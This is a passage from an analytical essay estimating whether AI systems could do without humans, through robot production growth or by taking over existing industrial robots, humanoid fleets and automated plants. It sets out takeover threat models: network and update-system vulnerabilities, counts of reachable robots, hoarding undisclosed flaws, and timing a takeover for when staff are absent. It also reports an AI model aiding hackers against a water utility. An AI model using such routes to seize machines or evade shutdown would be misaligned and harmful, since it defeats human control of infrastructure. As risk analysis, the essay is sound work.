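| Six years, the recent pace for robots of all kinds | 60 years |
| Two years, the pace of solar panels and smartphones | 20 years |
| One year | 10 years |
| One year at first, with costs halving every three doublings | 4.4 years |
| Five months, the uncorrected payback time | 4.2 years |

The doubling time matters far more than the starting number. If the true figure for 2026 were 100,000 robots, the AIs would need only one fewer doubling. The target also matters less than it might seem. Cotra speaks of millions of robot bodies and Lee of 100 million to a billion, but going from 50 million to a billion takes only a little over four more doublings.

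Shipments of humanoids are already growing at a pace near the bottom of the table. *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026) gives IDC's figure for 2025 as about 18,000, some six times as many as in 2024, which means shipments doubled every four to five months. Counterpoint's projection for 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months. But people built these robots, in an industry that started from almost nothing and could buy parts from existing suppliers. IDC (2026) expects slower growth, forecasting in April that annual shipments would pass 510,000 by 2030, which means doubling about once a year from the 2025 level.

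The robots of 2026 are not replacing many workers either. Counterpoint found that more than 60 per cent of those shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses 5 per cent. If those shares held all year, about 9,000 of the year's 50,000 robots would go to industrial work, and starting the table from that number would add two or three doublings. The average price also suggests that the machines are simple. IDC put revenue for 2025 at about $440 million, or roughly $24,000 a robot, far below the $100,000 that Davidson and Hadshar assumed.

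There are only early signs of the feedback loop that Davidson and Hadshar describe. AgiBot has put groups of robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. Tesla and Figure AI plan to use robots on the lines they are building, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. A robot that carries boxes in a robot factory speeds up production a little, but robots would have to do all the other work in the supply chain before they could double in number without people.

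### Ten years or fifty

In June 2026, Cotra forecast that AI would become self-sufficient in ten years, though she thinks it may well happen sooner. Lee forecast fifty years, with less than a 10 per cent chance of it happening within twenty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of it never happening. Cotra's forecast also includes the possibility that AI systems will use some radically new technology instead of ordinary robots, so her probability for robots alone must be somewhat lower.

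Lee's main reason is his experience reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he had visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee cannot say exactly why, but he suspects that the robots needed more engineering to make them reliable and easy to repair, that people still had to look after them, and that delivering lunches earned too little to cover these costs.

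Lee sees something similar in self-driving cars. Ten years ago, Waymo's software handled about 99 per cent of situations correctly, and observers found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent. Waymo's cars now work, but Lee expects the company to need years more to build enough of them and get permission to run them.

Thin profits and slow permits would slow the build-up of robots while companies are still deciding how many to make, even if an AI population fighting to survive could later ignore both. Cotra and Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, replied that chipmaking offers much stronger incentives than lunch delivery. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, can supply, and Collier noted that new American plants struggle to find trained staff. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but wasn't sure that robots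 would help much. He suspects that chipmakers have already automated most routine work and are short of rare expertise.

Lee's argument about repair is harder to answer because it applies to any robot population, whatever its motives. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Lee imagines a robot that no business would buy, because a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory every week.

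Wear also slows growth directly. A robot population that would double every year if no robot ever failed needs almost two years to double if its robots last three years on average and cannot be repaired. If they last less than about 17 months, they fail faster than the factories can replace them, and the population shrinks. Davidson and Hadshar's payback estimate leaves this out because it assumes each robot works day and night without breaking down. AgiBot seems to share some of Lee's concern. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), the company describes building a working prototype, preparing it for mass production and setting up long-term maintenance as "entirely separate challenges".

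Cotra asked Lee to suppose that everyone agreed robot bodies were as good as human ones and that production was doubling every year, and asked whether he would then extrapolate the trend. Lee accepted that manufacturing becomes very predictable once such growth has started, and that costs then fall along a learning curve. But he had doubts about repair, and about whether anyone would want so many humanoids. He argued that for most tasks a simpler machine can do 90 per cent of the work more cheaply, while a person fetches the parts. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs in this way and hire people for the rest.

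Cotra expects a general-purpose robot to take over that remainder. She thinks physical work will follow the same pattern as software, where programmers automated arithmetic and chess with specialised methods, but systems trained on a very broad range of text learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. She also suspects that today's humanoids are limited more by their software than by their bodies, in which case better AI could make existing robots useful.

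Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about when robots will be capable and durable enough to scale up, and less about how fast they could then multiply. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human worker to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. Growing from 50,000 robots to that range takes about 11 to 14 doublings, so at one doubling a year it would fit well within his estimate. If scaling up is the last step, Lee's median of fifty years implies that robots ready for it are about thirty to forty years away, while Cotra's forecast requires them very soon.

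Cotra and Lee both said what would change their minds. Cotra would want to see better robot hands, rising production and more automation in chip plants and power stations. If the software for general-purpose robots stopped improving, she would move her forecast for the robot route later. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their abilities, their cost and how easily people could repair them. He said a rapid rise in numbers, even of robots that were "not amazing", would suggest he was wrong. Shipments have roughly tripled in 2026, which is some evidence against his view. The evidence would be stronger if most of the robots were doing jobs that companies used to pay people to do.

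### Fast, but in plain sight

Robot production would grow fastest if companies converted existing factories. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates that once robots can do human physical work, production could reach a billion a year within five years, mostly by taking over capacity from the car industry. A billion robots of 70 kilograms each would weigh 70 million tonnes, compared with the perhaps 130 million tonnes of vehicles that carmakers worldwide produce each year. Todd also assumes that costs fall by 20 per cent with every doubling of production, so a thousandfold increase would cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000.

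Weight is a rough guide, however, because car plants do not make the precise gears, small motors and touch sensors that a robot hand needs. Suppliers of these parts would have to expand too. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study from the research group Epoch AI, therefore includes the supply of components as well as the time it takes to build factories. Todd started from about 10,000 robots a year, so production would have to grow tenfold every year for five years. The humanoid industry grew sixfold in 2025, from a tiny base.

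A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quickly could robots scale up?* guessed that the world could be making a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence arriving. Todd replied that profit margins of 90 per cent or more would create huge incentives. But he said the conversion could be slower than that because governments in the Second World War probably had stronger incentives and better coordination than companies would have.

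Even the quickest of these build-ups would be hard to hide, because companies would be closing car lines, ordering motors by the billion and advertising the robots, and analysts would be counting shipments every quarter. But observers might still misjudge its speed. Liao (2026) reports in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of China's humanoid shipments for 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 in the middle of that year. Forecasters who can be wrong by that much within a year could easily be wrong about when robots will reach the tens of millions.

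People might also see the robots coming and want more of them. Cheap robot labour would raise living standards, and Davidson and Hadshar expect rival states to compete for the military technology it would make possible. Binder argues that such competition makes it hard for any country to hold back. Chinese companies made about 95 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, by IDC's count, so an American decision to slow down would have little direct effect on production.

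Counting robots could also mislead people about when AI's dependence on humans could end, because AI systems would not need all their robots on the day they lost human help. Suppose they need 50 million robots in the long run, their robots can double in number every year without people, and their chips and power equipment would last six years. That leaves time for six doublings, so they could start with about 780,000 robots, provided these could keep the power on and build everything the growing population needed. Anyone waiting for the total to approach 50 million would think the AI systems were still years away from managing without people.

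## Whether existing robots and automated plants can be taken over remotely

An AI population that needed hundreds of thousands of robots would not have to wait for companies to build them if it could take over machines already in use. A factory takes a year or more to build, but an intruder could replace a robot's program in minutes. The AI's gain would depend first on which machines it could command with nobody on site to help. Getting those machines to produce anything useful is a separate and harder problem.

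The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association, counts industrial robots every year. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories had 5 million robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, including 354,000 in China. IFR (2026) reported in May that Chinese factories have about 2 million robots, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japanese factories.

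### What reprogramming involves

The standard definition of an industrial robot, which IFR (2026) uses, requires it to be "reprogrammable", which in practice means that its owner can change what the arm does without rebuilding it. A controller, a cabinet of computers near the arm, runs a stored program and turns each step into currents for the motors. Most owners set up the program with a teach pendant, a handheld device with a screen and a joystick. The technical manual of OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, describes the usual procedure, in which a trained worker switches the robot to manual mode and uses the pendant to teach it the task. The controller then repeats the stored program in automatic mode.

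Programmers can also write the program on an ordinary computer, test it on a simulated robot and then load it onto the real one. In 2017, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues noted in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* that some makers let anyone download the simulator and even the controller's own software. An AI could therefore practise on a copy. Each maker tends to have its own programming language, but that is probably a small obstacle for an AI that can read all the manuals. It would have more trouble finding out exactly where the parts, clamps and conveyors stand around a particular arm. A new program also changes only the robot's movements, so a welding robot still holds a welding torch until someone swaps the tool.

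An AI could reach the controller from a distance through the plant's own network or the maker's remote service. Quarta and colleagues describe "service boxes", routers that a maker uses to monitor and maintain its robots. Some of these use a mobile phone network. If the maker configures that network badly, the factories that use its robots can all connect to one another.

Machines differ in how open they are to remote connections. Some robots have no network connection, while others are connected to a plant network. Some makers update whole fleets over the internet, and some plants run all their robots from central software.

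### Isolated robots and robots on a plant network

Hannover Messe's *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026) describes the traditional robot cell as a fence, a controller, a handheld pendant and an emergency stop. An AI elsewhere cannot command such a robot unless a person or another robot walks up to the controller and loads a program. In 2018 Universal Robots, a Danish company whose robots work beside people, still advised customers not to put a robot on a network unless the job required it, according to CISA, the American cybersecurity agency.

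Newer robots exchange data with cameras, planning software, cloud services and remote maintenance systems. Many of the plant networks they use have grown over the years with few internal barriers, because people were afraid to change a working system.

Quarta and colleagues tested what an intruder on such a network could do. Their $75,000 installation used a common controller from ABB, a leading maker, and they took complete control of it over the network without a valid password. They could then shift the arm's path by up to two millimetres, enough to ruin some products, and make the operator's handheld control show that the motors were off when they were on. They did not attempt anything likely to break the arm. ABB fixed most of the flaws. Other makers' controllers have a similar design but not necessarily the same faults, so the experiment proved that a takeover was possible but did not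 show how many robots were vulnerable.

In 2020, CISA's *Robot Motion Servers* warned of a weakness that robots from many makers shared. Exploiting it required network access and extensive knowledge of industrial robotics. The need for such knowledge would deter most human intruders, but probably not a highly capable AI.

A more recent flaw in Universal Robots' machines let anyone who could reach a particular service on the robot over a network run commands on it without logging in. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) urged customers to install a fix. It said the robots are "not designed to be accessible directly from the Internet" and that a company firewall normally prevents this, but acknowledged that an attack could still come from the local network. At the time, CISA knew of no attack that had used the flaw.

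Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, agreed that these networks are generally not reachable from the public internet. But Mens told SecurityWeek, for its article *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, that the networks are often flat, with no internal barriers between devices. An intruder might therefore easily gain a first foothold and could then take over a whole fleet. Mens also said that many industrial robots have no remote management interface, which protects them from this kind of attack.

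### Fleets that their makers update

A manufacturer that updates its robots over the internet can send software to every robot that accepts the updates. An intruder who took control of the update system could do the same, without breaking into factories one by one.

Humanoid robots are the most worrying case because they can move around and use tools made for people. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes serious flaws across Unitree's entire fleet, including an encryption key shared by every robot. Unitree is one of the two largest humanoid makers, and its G1 humanoid shares software and cloud services with its robot dogs. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that a G1 sent data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. They also showed that an AI agent running on the robot could prepare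 an attack on Unitree's cloud. Yet they called the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme showed how to take full control of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot without a password from within Bluetooth range (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers*, 2026). Nobody had verified which software versions were safe when The Hacker News covered the discovery in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). But Laskov's *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (2026) notes that both of Laflamme's methods require the attacker to be close by. An AI could meet that requirement by using a hijacked robot in the same building, but it could not carry out the attack from another continent.

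A robot that regularly sends data to a server will not necessarily obey commands from it, so none of this amounts to taking over a fleet remotely. Modern Robotics & A.I. also reports a closer example, a flaw that let Shark robot vacuums command one another. *Гуманоидов из Китая уличили в шпионаже и объявили угрозой нацбезопасности* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the American government has moved against sales of Chinese humanoids, partly for fear of hijacked controls and tampered updates.

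These fleets are still small. Even an AI with complete control of Unitree's update system would gain at most the 18,000 or so humanoids built by August, plus the robot dogs. A compromised fleet would matter far more if humanoids became as numerous as their makers hope.

### Plants that run on central software

Quarta and colleagues mention a large car plant where central control and monitoring systems connect all 259 robots. An intruder who took over such a system might not have to attack each robot separately. The same is true of waterworks and power stations, where industrial controllers open valves and start pumps.

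Attackers have already reached controllers of this kind. *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) reports that they struck more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota in late July 2026. In the city of Braham, they disabled the computerised controls and briefly shut down the treatment plant. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) describes attackers changing the passwords on water-system controllers to lock the operators out. *427 or 4 Devices?* (Cheek, 2026) discusses a cyberattack that shut down a small British power generator for four days, also in July 2026. These attackers stopped equipment or locked operators out, but running a plant for one's own purposes takes much more knowledge of what happens inside it.

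Companies are connecting their office computers to their plant controls, a trend that Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* links to demand for more versatile robots. An AI might not need to break into these systems, because a company might well put it in charge of scheduling production and writing robot programs. It would then already have valid passwords, and a firewall would do little to stop it. Evidence from break-ins could therefore understate how many machines a future AI could control.

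### What software cannot override

Some parts of a robot work independently of its program. The ABB controller in Milan had a separate safety board, built mostly from relays and simple circuits, that blocked the arm in dangerous conditions. Users could not reprogram the board, and the emergency stop had its own electrical connection to it. In manual mode, the arm moved only while the operator held down a switch on the pendant. OSHA requires workers to isolate and lock off the power before most maintenance, and restoring the power must not by itself set the robot moving. Where these protections are physical, a remote intruder cannot release a pressed emergency stop, turn a key from manual to automatic or close a breaker that someone has locked open.

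Some of these protections rely on software. Quarta and colleagues found that some makers implemented emergency stops in software, and that some robots designed to work beside people had an on-screen switch between manual and automatic mode. An intruder could interfere with both. Using fewer hard-wired parts makes a robot more flexible, but it also means that more of the robot can be changed through software.

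A physical stop works only if somebody uses it, and a false display could delay them. But these devices would also hamper an AI after the people had gone. Safety standards require a deliberate confirmation before a stopped robot restarts. If a gate swung open or a falling part tripped a sensor, a robot with hard-wired safety controls could stay idle until something pressed the right button. An AI with no mobile robots in the building would gradually lose the use of its robot arms, even if it could still reach them over the network.

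Cutting the power is the simplest defence, because it works on any maker's equipment and against flaws nobody has found yet. Humanoids and other mobile robots would keep running until their batteries ran down, and would then need a charger. The main drawback is cost. Quarta and colleagues quote an executive at FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, who put the lost profit from unplanned downtime at up to $20,000 a minute. At that rate an hour's shutdown would cost $1.2 million, so a manager with only a vague suspicion might hesitate to order one.

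### How many robots could an AI reach?

Very few robots are directly visible from the internet. Quarta and colleagues found 28 using internet scanning services, when factories had roughly two million. At the same rate, about 70 of today's 5 million would be visible. The routers that connect industrial equipment are easier to find, and a search for one brand alone turned up 1,044. Trend Micro's *Industrial Router Risks in the Industry 4.0 Ecosystem*, which draws on the same research, identifies such routers as a major way into a factory.

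*2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) found about 180,000 industrial devices of all kinds exposed to the internet in 2025. Even if each controlled a robot, that would be less than 4 per cent of the world's industrial robots. Such counts depend heavily on method. In Britain, Cheek got 427 results by searching for devices that answered in a common industrial protocol, but only four by searching for particular product names. Cheek's fuller survey found 26 exposed controllers in Britain, compared with 383 exposed routers and building-automation systems.

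However, a scan cannot count the machines behind an exposed router, and in a plant like the one with 259 robots, one router could have hundreds behind it. A better estimate would be the number of robots in use multiplied by the share on a network, and by the share of those that an intruder could reach and command.

| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | 5 million | 5 million | 5 million | Measured (IFR, 2025) |
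| Share on a network | 20% | 50% | 80% | Assumed |
| Share of those an AI could reach and command | 1% | 10% | 50% | Assumed |
| Robots within reach | 10,000 | 250,000 | 2 million | Product of the above |

The highest estimate is 200 times the lowest, which reflects how little is known. The best evidence on the last share is a survey that Quarta and colleagues sent to 50 specialists, of whom 20 replied. About 30 per cent said that their robots were accessible from the internet, and 76 per cent had never had a professional security assessment. The sample is very small and old, but it suggests that 1 per cent is too low. But protections that software cannot override are a reason for a lower estimate, because a robot that is locked off or in manual mode cannot be taken over remotely, however weak its network security is.

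The estimate also leaves out professional service robots. Companies bought almost 250,000 of them in 2025, by IFR's count, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. These robots could matter out of proportion to their number because, unlike most industrial arms, they can move between workstations.

### Many makers, more connections

Even if 250,000 robots were reachable, a single attack would not take over all of them, because a flaw in one maker's software usually affects only that maker's machines. If that maker had built a tenth of the reachable robots, the middle estimate would drop from 250,000 to 25,000. The Chinese market is also split, with domestic makers supplying 55 per cent of the robots installed in 2025 and foreign makers the rest.

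This variety protects factories less than it seems to. Quarta and colleagues found that the leading makers' controllers had a common architecture and similar software. According to Umbelino, more than 500 hardware companies use the same program for industrial controllers, so a single flaw in it could affect many brands. An AI could also study many makers' software at once and keep the flaws it found secret until it had enough of them. AI is already helping human intruders. SecurityWeek has reported that Anthropic's Claude guided hackers towards industrial equipment during an attack on a water utility.

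A sudden worldwide takeover is unlikely while factories have staff. The AI would have to control thousands of plants at once, despite the differences between them, and workers at any plant could end its control there by opening a breaker. It would have a better chance if it waited until few people were on site, or until companies had given it control.

More robots are going online. IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which suggests about 2.9 million over the four years. If half of today's robots are connected to a network, nine in ten new ones will be, and owners scrap only unconnected ones, the number connected would rise from 2.5 million to about 5.1 million by the end of 2029. The middle estimate of robots within reach would then double to about half a million, even if companies protected their networks as well as they do now.

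## What seized machines could do without people

If an AI could command all 250,000 industrial robots in the middle estimate, it could move each arm however it liked. But making anything useful would depend on the equipment around each arm, which people chose for one job and keep supplied.

### One welding cell

In a robotic welding cell that makes brackets for car seats, clamps hold two pieces of pressed steel in a steel frame, or fixture, while a robot arm draws a welding torch along the seam. The torch melts a wire that unwinds from a spool, and a stream of gas keeps air away from the hot metal. A new program can change some parts of this cell but not others.

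| Part of the cell | What a new program can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | Path, speed and order of the welds | Reach and strength |
| Tool | Heat and wire speed, or the choice of tool if the cell has an automatic tool changer | A torch into a gripper |
| Fixture | When the clamps open and close | The shape of part that fits |
| Part feeder | Timing, and where the arm looks for parts if it has a camera | Which parts arrive |
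| Calibration | Most of it, if the cell has cameras or probes | A fixture that has come loose |
| Supplies | How fast the cell uses wire and gas | An empty spool |
| Repair | Slower movements that spare a worn joint | The worn joint |

An AI that took over this cell could make better or worse brackets within minutes, but it could not make pump housings. Those would need a new fixture and different pieces of steel, and the arm cannot leave its base to fetch them. According to *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2026), switching a conventional robot to a new task takes days to weeks, including reprogramming, retooling and recalibration. A capable AI could cut the programming time to almost nothing, but the robot would still need retooling.

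Even bracket production would soon stop. A 15-kilogram spool of wire lasts five hours if the arm uses three kilograms an hour. Bigger drums last for days, but someone still has to change them.

People do a great deal of this work. Fang and colleagues report that a modern car plant with 1,000 robots still employs 3,000 to 5,000 people. If other factories had the same ratio, the AI's 250,000 robots would normally work alongside about a million people.

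A seized factory is most useful to an AI if it already makes something the AI needs. A few dozen robot arms that make pumps, electric motors or other robots could help far more than a thousand that weld car bodies, which would do little for a data centre.

### Plants that run with the lights off

Some factories already run for long periods with nobody on the floor. According to TWI, a British engineering research organisation, this began with workers loading the machines at the end of the day shift and leaving them to run until the work was done. Later, automatic feeders kept the machines supplied. Few factories have become fully unmanned.

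The best-known example is FANUC, which uses its own robots to make more robots. At its Tsukuba Machining Factory, which opened in 2018, 13 groups of machines cut metal parts for robot arms. Each group has four to six machine tools and four to six robots. The robots pick raw pieces out of random piles with magnets or suction, and change their fingertips to suit the shape. If a camera fails to find a piece, the system tries again instead of stopping. Driverless carts carry the parts between stages, and a conveyor takes them to the robot factory next door.

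FANUC has automated several things the welding cell lacked, including part feeding, tool changes and recovery from small errors. It did so for a known family of metal parts, with equipment its engineers designed for the purpose. FANUC still describes visual inspection and screw inspection as difficult to automate.

Assembly is harder than machining. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* lists one plant where robots do everything from mounting circuit boards to final testing, but in others, workers assemble heavy parts alongside robots. About 80 per cent of the company's assembly work was automatic when Bloomberg profiled it, according to Slashdot's summary, *The Factory Where Robots Build Robots*.

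Estimates of how long FANUC's plants can run without people vary. FANUC mentions nights and weekends. Machine Design's *Barely There* cites an estimate of 50 robots a day for up to 30 days. Industrial Automation India also gives 30 days, but adds that people remain essential for preventive maintenance, programming and supervision. Running for a month after staff have serviced the machines and stocked supplies does not show that a plant could run for two. According to the Bloomberg profile, production stops when the storage space is full, so somebody also has to take the finished robots away.

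### Five hours of soldering

FANUC's unmanned cells mostly handle rigid metal. Soft parts such as cables are much harder for robots because they bend differently every time. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which robots soldered cables to electric motors at a factory in Pohang, South Korea. Specialized machines already did most of the other work on the line, but people had soldered the cables by hand.

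The cell had two arms, one with a two-finger gripper and one with a soldering iron. It also needed a seat and a motorised clamp for the motor, a cable holder, a solder feeder, cameras, and a laser scanner that slowed the arms when people came near. Each motor had three cables, each of which had to go into a hole less than a millimetre wider than its tip. The cameras could not always show when a cable had caught on the edge of its hole, so the engineers put a force sensor under the motor. If the sensor measured too much force, the arm pulled the cable back a few millimetres and tried again.

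Ordinary programs controlled the predictable movements. Small neural networks controlled the three steps that varied: picking up the motor, inserting the cables and guiding the iron. Each network learned from less than 20 minutes of recorded examples.

The cell made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, not counting three stoppages. It averaged 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 for an experienced worker. Two of the 324 joints failed, and a worker fixed each in about 47 seconds.

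Before the trial, one worker ran a coating machine, soldered the cables and tested the motors in turn, which took 319 seconds per motor. With a robot doing the soldering, all three jobs could happen at once, which would nearly double the output of that stage. But soldering is a small part of making a motor, which takes almost 3,200 seconds, so Kim and colleagues estimate that the whole process would produce only about 5 per cent more. They calculated this from the times of the separate stages rather than measuring it over months of production.

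A worker still loaded motors and cables and took away the finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes. Without that worker, the cell would probably have stopped within about 15 minutes. Solder jamming in the feeder caused one of the three stoppages. The other two occurred because the worker forgot to load the cables, which the cell had no way to detect.

The engineers later added monitoring for eight kinds of fault. The robot can correct two of them by itself, but for the other six it stops and waits for a person. In tests, the monitoring caught only 78 per cent of soldering failures, so people would still have to inspect the motors.

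Getting this far took over a year of work on site. The team tried having the robot learn by trial and error, but that required a lot of supervision and could easily damage the tip of the iron. The test lasted only five hours, and everyone on the team worked for Neuromeka, the robotics company that owns the factory. The result is still impressive for such a delicate job, and the team later repeated the process on a different robot mainly by adjusting its fixed positions. An AI that took over a finished system like this could copy it to similar cells much faster than people developed it.

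### Bodies or brains

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether today's humanoid robots are limited more by "bad bodies" or "bad brains", as Cotra put it. Cotra leans towards thinking that brains are the bigger problem.

If she is right, one software update could make a whole fleet of robots useful overnight. The number of capable robots would jump without anyone building a new one, and analysts who counted shipments would see no change. This is the strongest case that existing machines could suddenly end AI's dependence on humans. Davidson and Hadshar suggest in a note for Forethought that robots' software might lag behind other AI partly because data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Capable bodies could therefore accumulate for years before the software caught up.

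The software is a new kind of AI model that controls robots directly. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces these models to Google's RT-2 of 2023. RT-2 received a camera image and a written instruction, and output numbers that specified where the gripper should go, how it should turn and how far it should open. It repeated this with a new image after each small movement until the job was done. RT-2 was too big to run on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and sent its commands over a network.

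Google trained RT-2 by adding robot data to a model that had already learned from images and text on the internet. To collect that data, people spent 17 months steering 13 robots through more than 130,000 small tasks, such as opening drawers. RT-2 could then apply what it had learned from the internet to physical movement. For example, it could move a can of Coke to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data.

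Skills can also transfer from one kind of robot to another. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that a model called π0.7 folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold on much smaller, hobby-grade robots. It had used the industrial arms for other tasks but had no examples of them folding anything. This is the best evidence so far that one update could make many kinds of robot more useful. But the model already had some experience with those arms, and folding clothes doesn't require much precision.

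Progress in 2026 has been fast. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July, and Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, reported that one model could now control a humanoid's whole body, though its dexterity still lagged. Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists some of its gains over an earlier model:

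- closing the lid of a toolbox, from 0 to 93 per cent of attempts;
- taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, from 29 to 75 per cent;
- sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, from 0 to 52 per cent.

These gains favour Cotra's view because they came from changing the model on the same robot. A robot that never managed to close a toolbox with the old software could do it with the new software, so its body was evidently good enough already.

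The same model was also piloted on production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, where a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and put them in order for assembly, with a success rate of 96 per cent. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose how many attempts this covered, how long the pilot lasted or how fast the line ran.

At one bracket a minute, a 96 per cent success rate means a mistake about every 25 minutes. On a line with 50 such stations, each product would go through two failures on average. Fang and colleagues think such a line could run with only remote supervision if each station were about 99.99 per cent reliable, but not if it were less. The missing details about how the robot failed matter, because a robot that notices a dropped bracket and picks it up again does much less harm than one that stops the line.

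General AI models are becoming useful for controlling robots too. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry in a competition for simulated household robots. The team assigned 14 tasks to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because the model could do some tasks that a purpose-trained robot model could not. This supports the idea that better reasoning can enable new physical skills. However, simulations leave out problems such as worn gears and flat batteries unless their designers include them.

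### The case for bodies

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot, thinks that today's humanoids will not become dexterous however much money companies spend on training them. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that human skill depends on touch. The hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes a video in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and drops matches, and takes four times as long.

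Brooks also thinks that robot companies are collecting the wrong data. Many train their robots on videos of people working, which show how hands move but not what they feel. Speech and image recognition systems learned from huge amounts of data, but only after engineers had worked out how to extract the important parts of the signal. Nobody has done this for touch, so Brooks doubts that more video will solve the problem. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

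His other objection is that no robot hand with jointed fingers has been strong and durable enough for real industrial work, though engineers have built many. Factories mostly use suction cups or simple grippers with two parallel jaws. Brooks has decades of experience with these problems, but he also has a commercial interest, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots. He believes investors in humanoids are wasting their money (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

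Lee shares the doubts about hands and also worries about wear, repair and energy use. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars and runs for only an hour or two on a battery. Better software might help it move more gently and waste less energy, but could not give it a new battery or replace a worn motor.

Robots that people control remotely help separate the two problems, because they have a human brain and a machine body. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimated from videos that robots trained on demonstrations by remote operators are precise to about one to three centimetres. That is enough for folding towels but far too coarse for the Pohang cables, which had less than a millimetre to spare. Poor controls explain part of this, since the operators can feel very little of what the robot touches. But if skilled people can't do delicate work with a robot, an AI with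 only the same cameras and grippers would probably struggle too.

However, the cell in Pohang did this delicate work with an ordinary two-finger gripper, a clamp to hold the motor still and a force sensor in the table. Collier mentioned a similar argument to Cotra and Lee. Self-driving cars make up for the limits of their cameras with radar and lasers, so robots might make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors. The trial partly supports both sides. Brooks is right that sight was not enough, but one well-placed sensor solved the problem without the need for thousands in the fingertips.

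The same trial is evidence that general-purpose software would not quickly master precise industrial tasks. The team also tried π0.5, an earlier general-purpose model from the company that made π0.7, training it on the same small amount of data. It inserted cables less reliably than either the team's own networks or conventional programs. A newer model or more data might change that.

Brooks also sets a higher standard than a surviving AI population would need, because he asks whether humanoids can replace workers at the same speed in an unchanged workplace. The woman with numb fingertips did eventually light her match. An employer might not accept work that took four times as long, but an AI with idle robots could accept it. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if somebody redesigned other machines with bigger knobs. Brooks also warns that full-sized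 humanoids can injure people when they fall. That would matter less in an empty factory, though a falling robot could still wreck equipment.

Whether hardware or software limits robots therefore depends on the task. Software seems to be the main obstacle to carrying, sorting and loading, so an update could quickly make existing robots better at them. Fine repairs need better hands or specially built equipment, and long unattended work needs durable machines. A sudden software advance could plausibly give an AI population many more useful robots at once, but it would not by itself replace everyone who keeps a factory running.

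### Retooling for war

An AI that needed new products from existing factories would have to retool them. American carmakers did this on a huge scale in the Second World War, when they switched from civilian cars to weapons. The best-known example is Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, which mass-produced the B-24 bomber.

Ford built Willow Run as a new factory rather than converting a car plant, so it shows how long a car company needed to build, equip and master an aircraft line. Ford broke ground in the spring of 1941 and completed the first bomber there about a year and a half later, in the autumn of 1942. It did not reach its goal of a bomber an hour until 1944. At its peak, the plant employed more than 40,000 people.

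Even with generous government funding and a design that another company was already building, Ford had to make thousands of special tools and alter many of them when the design changed. A plant switching to a simpler product, or to one closer to what it made before, would need less time.

Some of Ford's delays would not affect an AI, such as those caused by many workers having nowhere to live nearby and large numbers quitting. An AI could also plan the tools and the layout much faster than Ford's engineers did. But machines would still have to cut the tools, and something would have to carry them into place and adjust them. Ford had tens of thousands of workers for this, while an AI population without people would have only its mobile robots. An AI might take more or less than eighteen months, but a complete change of product within weeks looks unlikely.

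### A few mobile machines among many fixed ones

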